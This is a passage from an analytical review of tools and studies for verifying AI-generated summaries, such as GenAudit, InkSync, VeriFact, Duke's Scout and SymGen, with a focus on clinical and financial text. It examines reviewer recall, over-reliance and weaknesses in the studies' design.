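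Suppose GenAudit flagged 55% of the errors, as it did for natural errors in news summaries, and the reviewers accepted 95% of those flags. The flags would then account for 52.3 of the 79.4 percentage points. The other 27.1 points would have to come from the 45% of errors without a flag, so the reviewers would have found about 60% of those. This is close to the 62.2% they found without help, which would suggest they kept reading the unflagged text about as carefully as before.

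A much lower figure would be a warning sign that reviewers are taking the absence of a flag as approval, reading unflagged text less carefully and missing errors they would have caught without the tool. Overall recall may still rise, because the tool catches more errors than the reviewers newly miss. The problem would show up in daily use if summaries contained a kind of error the tool seldom flags.

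Krishna and colleagues do not report this figure in the main text of their paper, nor the share of the added errors that GenAudit flagged. The answer depends heavily on that share, as the same calculation with other values makes clear:

| Assumed share of errors flagged | Recall from accepted flags | Implied recall on unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 69% |
| 55% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 67% | 43% |
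| 76% | 72% | 30% |

The value in the last row is GenAudit's recall on the Wikipedia test articles. If its recall was the same on the added errors, the reviewers found only 30% of the errors it missed, about half the rate they achieved without it. The published result of 79.4% is therefore consistent with either no over-reliance on GenAudit or a lot.

The appendix contains limited evidence on this question. The prompt for adding errors came from SummEdits, a benchmark of altered summaries, on which GenAudit had a balanced accuracy of 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a checker marks as faulty and the share of sound ones that it passes. A score of 75% is inconclusive because it could come from high recall with many false alarms or from low recall with few.

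Even with the missing figure, 62.2% would not be quite the right comparison, because the errors a tool misses may also be harder for people to find. A better experiment would run the tool on every summary, hide its output from half of the reviewers, and compare how many of the unflagged errors each group found. Reviewers with the tool may also run out of time, since they have to deal with the flags first, so researchers should repeat the experiment without a time limit.

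Bedi and colleagues do report such a split for omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the software's flags for omissions and unsupported statements. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves, or about half of those not flagged. Without flags, they found 50.4% of all omissions, so the flags don't seem to have made them worse at finding other omissions.

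The combined figure of 79.0% was measured more leniently than GenAudit's 79.4%, because it counts every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of the omissions, and the improvement over 50.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The flags did not clearly improve the final summaries either. When GPT-5 relabelled the edited texts, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points with or without flags.

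The flags on unsupported statements had even less visible effect. Clinicians changed 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. They did not just follow the flags, and one of the three reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch. All three clinicians were also co-authors of the study, so they may have been more aware of the software's limits than ordinary users.

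### InkSync: edits that add new facts

GenAudit's model is supposed to take its corrections from the source. Other writing tools suggest text from the model's general knowledge, which a reviewer can't check by reading the source. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a text editor designed for such edits. For example, if a user asks GPT-4 to tailor a travel agency's email to a customer who loves food, it might propose edits that name particular restaurants. InkSync shows these edits in the text as deletions and insertions that the user can accept or dismiss.

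InkSync has three stages of protection. In the first, *warn*, GPT-4 labels each of its edits by whether it adds new information, and the editor shows a warning next to those that do. The label doesn't indicate whether the information is true, which would be harder for the model to judge. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, they agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5%.

In the second stage, *verify*, the user can ask to check an edit. The software then generates web searches, which the user can open, read and refine before marking the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain. In the third stage, *audit*, the same person or someone else opens a view of the finished document that highlights any remaining AI-written text, with a separate colour for new information. This stage would suit a discharge summary that a junior doctor edits and a senior doctor signs.

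In a study with 35 people, the researchers tested all three stages on emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. They secretly instructed GPT-4 to put subtle errors into every other reply, so about half of the suggested edits were wrong. Without warnings or verification, participants kept only 23.4% of the wrong edits out of their emails, compared with 43.5% when they had both.

The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the number of wrong edits that people accepted, but in the results the number fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, or about 26%. Participants also appear to have done the task without help first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

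Lack of time is probably one reason so many errors remained. Participants started about two verifications per email, averaging 44 seconds each, although GPT-4 had suggested about six edits. Checking all six would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes they had for editing. Warning people about every new fact is of limited use if they have time to check only a third of the warnings.

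Adding an audit raised the share of wrong edits prevented or detected to 73%, so the auditors caught about half of the errors left after the first check. They had five minutes solely for checking, which may have helped as much as the highlighting. No group audited the emails without highlights, so the study can't separate the two effects.

These percentages shouldn't transfer directly to summaries, because the participants were checking travel tips against the web, while a doctor who finds an unfamiliar diagnosis in a summary should check it against the patient's record. A web search could confirm that a drug treats migraine, but not that this patient takes it. The warning would still be useful in a summary tool, because a suggested edit that adds information absent from the source is nearly always a mistake.

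### Later correction tools

Several other tools suggest corrections, but their developers mostly tested them without reviewers. FLEEK (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) splits a sentence into small facts, turns each one into a question and looks for the answer on the web and in a database. It colours each fact according to how well the evidence supports it, and users can open the evidence and request a revision. On two sets of 50 test items, about 73% of the revisions were correct. More than half of the bad revisions came from mistakes in earlier steps, such as extracting the wrong fact. A reviewer who sees only the proposed revision would have trouble noticing such a mistake.

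*MEDICO*, by Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), adds an explanation of each verdict and repeats the correction up to five times, stopping once the text passes its own error detector. Despite its name, the tool checks general facts rather than medical ones. The reported pass rate of 97% to 98% is the share of corrected answers that passed this detector, not the share that people judged correct. The detector also passed 7% of the wrong answers before any correction. Rewriting a text until it passes a checker may fix the error or introduce one that the checker can't detect.

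*FACTS & EVIDENCE*, by Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), mainly adds user control over the evidence. The tool collects several web sources for each claim and calculates a credibility score, the share of the evidence that supports the text. Users can exclude certain sources, such as blogs, and see how the score changes. The tool doesn't suggest edits. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on a benchmark but did not test whether the display helped users. About half of the 30 mistakes they examined came from failing to retrieve the right evidence, which a user might notice by opening the sources.

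In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to give the evidence, the error type, a justification and a correction. They deliberately created the errors used in training, including some that would matter in finance. One presents forecast growth as actual growth, and another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue".

On test errors that the researchers had created in the same way as the training errors, the model identified the type of error, or the absence of one, with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 92%. The best general model they tested, GPT-4o, reached 65%. On FRANK, an older benchmark where the task was only to judge whether the text was correct, the new model scored 77%, about the same as GPT-5. Training on artificial errors seems to help most with errors of the same kind. People checked the quality of the study's data, not whether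 the four outputs help a reviewer. The written justification could even do harm. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied more on wrong answers when they saw AI explanations than when they saw retrieved passages.

Corrections can also keep a summary up to date as its source changes, which would be useful for a patient who is still in hospital. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) describes a method for finding the outdated parts of a summary and rewriting only those. On one dataset, it reduced the average number of outdated claims per summary from 1.97 to 1.36, though writing a new summary worked better when much had changed. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which claims were outdated, and the researchers present this audit as a supplement to human evaluation.

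Automatic checkers are still far too unreliable to replace the reviewer. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, level with the best published checker in November 2026. If 5% of statements were unsupported, and a checker caught 79.5% of those and passed 79.5% of the rest, only about one in six of its flags would be right. Hobbs and Hinson's software combines several models' answers and records the evidence behind each verdict, which would at least give the reviewer something to check a flag against.

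Some recent studies did involve people. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), 25 computer science students rated summaries that software had already corrected. Their ratings can show whether the corrected text is good, but not whether a reviewer using the tool would catch a bad correction.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) is closer to the reviewer's task. Its tool splits summary sentences into claims and arranges the sources on the screen to guide the user to the relevant ones. It shows each verdict with a reason and the highlighted evidence. Users checked summaries more accurately and efficiently with this layout than with an ordinary list of citations that also highlighted the evidence sentences. The arrangement of the evidence may matter as well as its quality when a summary draws on many documents.

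## Clinical summaries linked to the patient record

A citation that names only a document in the patient record can leave the reviewer with several pages to read. Some newer tools link directly to the relevant passage. They select that passage in different ways, which affects which errors a reviewer can find by following the link.

### Click-to-inspect

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool from Abstractive Health, a New York company. The summary appears on the left of the screen. When a clinician clicks a sentence in it, the tool opens the original note on the right, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

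The software finds the match with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software keeps a record of which note each summary sentence came from. It splits that note into sentences, computes an embedding for each, and compares them with the embedding of the summary sentence. The measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists $a$ and $b$ is

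$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The score is 1 when the numbers in both lists have the same proportions, and close to 0 when the lists are unrelated. The software links the summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest score as evidence. It labels the summary sentence "verified" if that score is 0.70 or more, and "unverified" otherwise. Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 through an internal clinical review of the links, without formal validation.

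A high score means that two sentences are alike, but one may not support the other. Suppose the note has "no history of stroke" and the summary has "history of stroke". A simplified embedding might use three numbers, for stroke, the past and negation, with (2, 2, 0) for "history of stroke" and (2, 2, 1) for "no history of stroke". Their cosine similarity is $8/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{9})$, or about 0.94, so the software would class a dangerous error as verified. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and the score would differ, but the two phrases would still share their subject and almost all their words. The software can also miss real support. "CVA 2015" supports "history of stroke", because CVA stands for cerebrovascular accident, but the phrases have no words in common and the software doesn't expand abbreviations before comparing them.

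The link works well here because a clinician who clicks on the false sentence will immediately see the "no". The "verified" label is the greater risk because it gives clinicians a reason not to click.

A single link also can't cover a statement that draws on several sentences. For example, a summary might include the sentence "Metformin stopped because of worsening kidney function". In the note, one line records that the doctor stopped metformin, a diabetes drug. Another gives a lower kidney result, and a third records that the drug gave the patient severe diarrhoea. The link will probably lead to the first line, which confirms that the doctor stopped the drug but gives no reason. The clinician would need all three lines to suspect that the summary gives the wrong reason. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that a summary sentence can combine several sentences from a note, but they show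 only the best match to keep the screen simple. GenAudit can highlight several source sentences for one statement.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer clinical questions and back up their claims with verbatim quotes from reference material. The quotes often didn't support every detail of the claim, and a quote that supports most of a wrong statement may make it more convincing.

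The click-to-inspect study tested whether clinicians liked the interface. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians tried it on synthetic patient charts in half-hour video sessions. Their average rating on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, was 86.25 out of 100, which is high. They said one click was much easier than scrolling through a whole note.

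The researchers did not measure how long checking took, how accurate it was or whether anyone caught an error. They had also refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback before the sessions, so there may have been few errors to catch. All three authors disclose that they own shares in Abstractive Health, and two of them co-founded it. Clinicians could give a tool a high usability score because it helps them find errors or merely because it makes them comfortable with the summary.

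Participants said they wanted to verify only the sentences that were important, surprising or likely to affect a decision. This makes sense when time is short, but they might never check an error that looks ordinary, such as a valve problem summarized as "moderate" when the cardiologist called it "severe".

### Summaries built from set questions

The heart-failure system in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* is designed around what a doctor needs to know when a patient arrives at the hospital. Specialists wrote a "summary bundle", a fixed list of items for this disease, such as ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat). A language model searches recent discharge summaries, family doctors' notes and cardiology notes for each item. The software groups the findings by item, and the model turns them into a summary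 that highlights trends and disagreements between notes. A list at the bottom gives the type and date of each source note.

A fixed list makes some omissions visible. If a free-form summary doesn't mention the ejection fraction, the reader may not notice, but an empty entry under that heading is hard to miss. The list helps only with the items on it and the notes the software searches, so a kidney specialist's letter about a possible transplant could still go unmentioned.

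In the pilot, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the record alone for some patients and the record plus the summary for others.

| Measure | Record alone | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 51 seconds saved are also small compared with the effect of practice, since physicians averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last.

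Physicians who relied on the summary more finished faster (a correlation of −0.62), which supports the more optimistic reading of this pilot. But they chose when to rely on it, and may have relied on it mostly for patients with simple histories, who would have taken less time anyway.

The pilot also measured how physicians use a summary with references, which is rarely studied. When physicians had one, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. This share varied by topic. It was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures but only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Answers from the summary were about as accurate as those from the record (88.0% and 86.4%). However, the researchers did not plant any errors, so they could not measure how often physicians would have accepted a wrong entry.

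Physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them. Several also wanted to see who wrote the original note, which would help when two notes conflict.

### VeriFact: a verdict based on many passages

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, use similarity only to find candidate passages, and a language model then judges whether they support the statement. Their software splits the summary into whole sentences or into short claims with one fact each. It splits the notes in the patient's record the same way and stores the results in a database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts by meaning and shared words, and a second model reads each candidate together with the claim to rank them. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, then compares the claim with these facts and gives one of three verdicts:

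- supported
- not supported, if the record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it
- not addressed, if the record doesn't mention it

In one example, an AI summary claimed that a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, he had the tube for a procedure. A link to the most similar sentence might have led to a note confirming the tube, and a hurried reviewer might have stopped there. VeriFact labeled the claim "not supported" and gave the correct reason. Splitting the text into claims can also create errors. When the software split a sentence listing several tests and findings, it produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, although that scan does not examine the eyes.

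To test the verdicts, 25 clinicians judged statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians judged each statement, and their majority vote became the reference label. When all three disagreed, additional clinicians settled the label. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, one person would need more than an hour to check the 30 claims in the summary about the breathing tube.

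The table shows the results for the AI-written summaries. The last row is a rough estimate, explained below.

| Agreement | Short claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact with the reference label | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| One clinician with the correct label (estimate) | about 94% | about 92% |

VeriFact's best result rose to 93.2% in the version published in the journal NEJM AI in December 2025, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

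Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician, but the first two rows don't measure the same thing. Two clinicians can disagree because either of them is wrong, whereas the reference label has already filtered out many individual mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and each clinician independently picks the right one with probability $p$. Two clinicians then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. For this to equal 88.5%, $p$ must be about 94%. By this estimate, VeriFact is about as accurate as a clinician on whole sentences and somewhat less accurate on short claims. That would still be impressive for software that can check every statement without fatigue.

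Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker finds errors, because most statements in AI summaries are correct. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in the example as supported. A checker that marked all 30 as supported would have matched 90% of those verdicts without flagging a single error.

The clinicians rarely agreed on what was an error, so the reference labels are least certain for the statements a reviewer most needs to catch. For AI-written claims that at least one of the three clinicians marked as "not supported", average agreement was only 34%. That is about what you would get if nearly all of these claims had split the clinicians two to one, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees in a split (33%).

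VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing its two negative verdicts, "not supported" and "not addressed", the second of which is meant for invented content. In one of its best configurations, it never marked a sentence from an AI summary as "not addressed". It may have marked invented content as "not supported" instead, which would still be a useful warning.

The data limit how far these figures generalize. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final set of 13,070 statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The clinical notes come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, mainly from intensive care, and many ward and clinic notes are missing. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so if doctors have copied an old misdiagnosis from note to note, it can mark the same mistake in a summary as supported.

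A hospital would get more useful flags by running VeriFact before a doctor edits the draft. The doctor may add something the patient said at the bedside, and VeriFact will probably flag it because it isn't in the record. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on short claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79% as people add such information.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact's verdicts, but not whether reviewers catch more errors when they see them. Stanford already uses an adapted version of the method to monitor summaries from ChatEHR, a chat tool that answers questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. False alarms would keep these estimates above zero even if every summary were perfect, so the estimates are better for spotting changes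 over time than for judging a single summary.

### Physicians who checked everything

Showing good evidence next to a good draft doesn't necessarily save time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page editor for reports to patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. A small language model drafts each section from medication lists, device readings and a short conversation with the patient. Charts appear next to the text they support, so a physician can check a sentence about rising blood pressure against the readings without opening another screen.

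Three physicians each reviewed eight draft reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own reports (4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant equal) and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor concern and no critical safety issues. Writing such a report themselves usually takes 15 minutes or more, yet they rated the drafts about the same on time saved (4.79 on average), and one physician rated them clearly worse on this measure.

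Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". A physician remains responsible for the report and so has to check all of it, however accurate the drafts usually are. They add that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI, which gives physicians another reason to be thorough.

This explanation is plausible, but the pilot did not test it. A test would need to vary the physicians' responsibility, for example by telling some of them that a colleague would check the report again. The time result is also a rating rather than a timed measurement. The physicians who reviewed the drafts also judged their safety, so any error they overlooked would not appear in the results.

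But the patient-message simulation and the Romanian survey showed that people responsible for a text don't always check all of it, or check it well. If the three physicians did check every line, their experience suggests that putting evidence beside the text makes a full review easier but not much shorter.

### What links leave hidden

VeriFact, like evidence links, can't show what a summary leaves out. A summary may omit a diagnosis, a test result, or the reason for a decision. A missing reason is harder to notice because the decision is still in the summary.

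*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Reddit discussion in which a rehabilitation clinician received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it did not explain why the patient was on an unusual combination of painkillers or a particular dose of an epilepsy drug. It also did not state whether there had been a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

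Evidence links would probably have made this summary look better than it was. Each drug would have linked to a matching entry in the medication record, and a checker like VeriFact could have marked every statement as supported. The clinician already had the list of drugs and needed the reasoning behind it to decide whether to continue them. Links would also be of little use to a clinician who couldn't open the other hospital's record.

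Atiku and colleagues use newborn discharge to show how much of this reasoning may never reach the record. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends partly on what nurses see at the bedside and what the parents have learned. In one thread, a parent described a physician who wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube until the nurses argued for one more day. If nobody wrote down the nurses' reasons, a summary of the notes couldn't include them, and a reviewer would have to ask the nurses, since they couldn't find the reasons by following links to the notes or searching for omissions.

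This evidence is suggestive at best. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public threads and observed no use of AI in newborn discharge. The newborn discussions show where knowledge is kept, and separate ones describe AI documentation. The finding about missing reasons rests mainly on the rehabilitation clinician's post and its replies.

In the same study, several clinicians discussing a summary tool built into the patient record said it was useful because it linked each statement to its note. One always read the summary, checked the consultation details and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent. That clinician knew what a complete summary should contain, which the links alone could not have shown.

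Clinicians in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) test for omissions by listing the key facts about a patient, and a panel of language models checks whether the summary includes each one. If the list contains "epilepsy drug started after a seizure, reduce after three months", a summary with only the drug and dose fails that check. The method works well for comparing tools before a hospital buys one. It is less practical for everyday review, because a clinician would have to read the record to write the list, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

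### Links in everyday hospital use

The largest deployment with detailed figures is Scout, a tool that Duke University Health System built for searching and summarizing patient records. Every claim in an answer has a citation, and clicking it opens an "evidence card" with the original note or data point. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months, and about 40% of those tasks were summaries.

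An earlier randomized trial, summarized by Yeh and colleagues, found that Scout cut the time for clinical tasks by 37.6%. Answers produced with Scout were more complete than those from the record alone and at least as accurate, within the margin the researchers had set. A manual review of 187 claims found no fabrications, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, more than a third of answers with 30 claims would contain a fabrication.

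Duke saves each answer with its citations, and the published analysis covers adoption, cost and types of request. It doesn't report how often users open an evidence card, which would be the most direct sign of whether they check the answers. Checking matters at Duke because users can save their own prompts for reuse, and those who save them for personal use are responsible for checking every output. Only two of the 752 saved prompts had passed the review for use across the health system.

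Two defects show what this checking might have to catch. In the first, part of the search could fail midway, so Scout could in principle have written an answer without any supporting evidence. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the final answer. Software can reliably detect this kind of failure because the evidence is absent.

The second defect, which was harder to see, appeared when clinicians tested a prompt for discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. For example, a model might turn "10 mg daily, as 5 mg morning and evening" into 20 mg. The result looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers familiar with how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. A citation to the right line would not have been enough for anyone else to catch it. Duke now tells the model to copy medication details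 word for word and not to calculate doses, which also makes the details easier to compare with the source. The clinicians found the problem before any affected summary reached a patient's chart.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note after Small and colleagues found more invented content in AI drafts edited by residents than in summaries the residents wrote themselves. Repeating the experiment with the links in place would show whether they help. The residents had three minutes to edit, so they would have had time to open only a few links.

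In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts with citations and automatic cross-checks, as Jill Hughes reported for TechTarget. The doctors used AI-generated text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), and missing details were the main concern. The 57% figure suggests that doctors did not accept the drafts automatically, but it does not measure whether they checked them. A doctor may ignore a good draft out of habit or paste in a bad one without opening a citation.

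A larger trial may not fill this gap. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day randomized trial in which half of 284 physicians get AI summaries of their patients' charts. The primary outcome is how demanding physicians say their work is, and other outcomes include time spent in the record system.

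## SymGen: text linked to table cells

Click-to-inspect and VeriFact search for evidence after a model has written the summary, so each link is a guess about where a statement came from. When the source is a table, the model can instead write a link to a table cell, and a program then fills in the number. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this method SymGen, short for "symbolically grounded generation".

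### Links that come before the numbers

SymGen works in four steps:

1. The user supplies the data as named fields. For example, a field called `revenue.q3_2026` might hold the value 412.
2. The model writes the summary, but puts a field's name in double curly braces wherever its value belongs. This is a symbolic reference.
3. A program replaces each reference with the value and highlights it.
4. When the reviewer hovers over a highlighted number, a tooltip describes the field, and the matching table cell lights up.

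In a second version, the model first writes an ordinary summary and then rewrites it with references. This roughly doubles the text the model must generate and was unreliable with GPT-3.5.

When a link is added after a number is written, the number and the linked cell can disagree. If a model miscopies 412 as 421, a reviewer can catch the mistake by following a link to the right cell. SymGen prevents this mistake in numbers the model inserts by reference, because the program copies the value from the cell. But the model can still choose the wrong cell, and the number will match it. The reviewer therefore has to compare the cell's label with the sentence, since the values will always agree.

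Finding links afterwards is also harder when a value appears more than once. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, describes thousands of result entries, many with the same value for different quantities. The main difficulty there is working out which entry a claim refers to.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the references in summaries of 20 basketball games, using a dataset averaging 644 fields per game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right field for 99.8% and 99.5% of their references. A simple program that searched the finished text for each field's value was right only 35% and 46% of the time, respectively. Three of the paper's authors judged the references. Better matching software would narrow the gap, since this program ignored the words around each number.

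### An earnings summary, part by part

Suppose a software company publishes this table:

| $ million | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 412 | 404 | 389 |
| Subscription revenue | 301 | 296 | 290 |

The summary reads, "Revenue rose 5.9% to $412 million." It has three kinds of content:

| Part of the sentence | Origin | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | Copied from one cell | Row and quarter |
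| 5.9 | Formula using two cells | Both inputs and the formula |
| "Revenue", "rose", "$", "million" and the rest | The model's own wording | Agreement with the labels, the direction of change and the unit |

The growth rate is not in the table, so the model has to write a formula for it:

$$\frac{412-389}{389}\times 100 \approx 5.9.$$

SymGen allows such formulas and keeps the links to their inputs, so the reviewer can see that the 5.9 came from 412 and 389. If the model writes "5.9" directly, the number has no highlight. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* presents missing highlights as a benefit, because they show reviewers where to look more closely.

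The word "rose" also needs checking. In one of the financial tests described below, the model referred to the right values for several companies but misidentified the highest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that writing field names instead of numbers made the values harder for the model to compare.

### Three errors that survive

The model takes its values from the second row, which is the wrong one, and writes, "Revenue rose 3.8% to $301 million." Both numbers match their cells and the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer can spot the error only from the row's label, "Subscription revenue."

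A formula can use a figure from the wrong period. For example, the model writes, "Revenue rose 2.0% from a year earlier to $412 million." The 412 is right, but the formula for the 2.0% compares it with 404, the previous quarter's figure. A reviewer who hovers only over the 412 will miss this error.

**Wrong cause.** The model writes, "Revenue rose 5.9% to $412 million on strong demand for subscriptions." Every number is right, but no cell gives a reason for the increase. The stated cause is also doubtful, because subscriptions account for only $11 million of the $23 million increase. To check it, the reviewer has to read what the company wrote about its results, which is outside the table.

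The first two errors are common among current models' mistakes. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call them "right number, wrong account". They asked three AI agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked each number in the answers against its source. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 as 7,832, the figure in a first-quarter report, instead of 9,227. Asked for ExxonMobil's current debt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave 4,892, the amount of long-term debt due within a year, instead of 4,955.

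The agents' digits and arithmetic matched the cited sources in 95% to 99% of the claims that the software could score. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had either the right number for the wrong account or correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Excluding the arithmetic cases, the share is 54% to 72%.

These agents wrote their numbers themselves, so the results don't show how often they would choose the wrong cell with SymGen. The results do suggest that recent models rarely make the mistake that automatic copying prevents. The tooltip is probably the more useful part of SymGen today, provided it shows the company, row, period and unit.

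Even a full label may not be enough for a reviewer to check a value. In the quarterly reports that large US investors file on their holdings, values are in thousands of dollars if the report was filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on. The rule is in the form's instructions, and a reviewer who doesn't know it could accept a value that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Text quality and the financial questions

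To check whether adding references made the summaries worse, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared SymGen with ordinary prompting on 364 biographies of fictional people and 100 basketball games. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference text. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4's biographies scored 36.8 or 37.6 with references, depending on the version of SymGen, and 32.4 without. Its basketball summaries scored 7.0 or 8.3 with references and 9.1 without. BLEU doesn't measure accuracy, so these results mainly show that the text stayed readable.

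Sometimes a reference failed because the field didn't exist or the model made a syntax error. The program then prints "undefined", which a reviewer can hardly miss. In the worst setting, 4% of the summaries had at least one such failure.

Another test checked whether a model would use the data it was given or repeat facts from its training, as it might repeat a company's old profit figure after a restatement. The model wrote obituaries of famous scientists, some from data with deliberately altered facts. GPT-3.5 answered questions about each obituary, and the researchers compared the answers with the data. Without examples in the prompt, 71.8% of the answers with SymGen matched the data, compared with 69.1% without it. With two examples, the figures were 78.6% with SymGen and 79.3% without it, so the references made little difference.

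The only financial data were 32 questions about companies, such as which of two had the larger market value or how their operating margins compared. The models received the figures from AlphaVantage, a market data provider. These are the numbers of acceptable answers when the prompt had no examples:

| Model | Ordinary answer | References from the start | References added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
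| GPT-3.5 | 30 of 32 | 21 of 32 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

The differences for GPT-4 are too small to mean much, but GPT-3.5 clearly got worse. One of the paper's authors judged the answers and accepted any correct conclusion, even if the reasoning was wrong. An analyst reading a summary would care about the reasoning too. The test did not use earnings reports, and no reviewers took part.

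Formulas helped with difficult arithmetic. On 200 school mathematics problems with some numbers made very large, GPT-4 solved 64% when it calculated in ordinary text and 75% with SymGen. A method that has the model write a computer program solved 79.5%.

### Sixty people checking basketball summaries

For the user study, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each to check four basketball game summaries against a table of statistics. Only two of the summaries had links. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, and participants earned a reward for correct answers.

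To create an error, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value was within two units of the original. Every error was therefore a reference to the wrong cell, like the wrong row in the earnings example. In a practice round, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. The tooltip showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

| Average | With links | Without links |
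|---|---|---|
| Time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The links saved about half a minute per summary, or 20%, but participants were no more likely to find the errors. Reviewers did find more errors with help from GenAudit, which points to suspected errors, whereas SymGen only shows where each number came from.

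The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. Each condition had at most 120 judgments, about half of them on faulty summaries, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants were slightly more confident with the links but no more accurate, which could become a problem if confident reviewers start to check less.

The researchers planted no errors in the unhighlighted text, so it is unknown whether highlights lead people to examine that text more carefully, as MIT EECS suggests, or to spend their time on the numbers because those are easy to check. This matters for earnings summaries because a false claim about what caused a result would be in the unhighlighted text.

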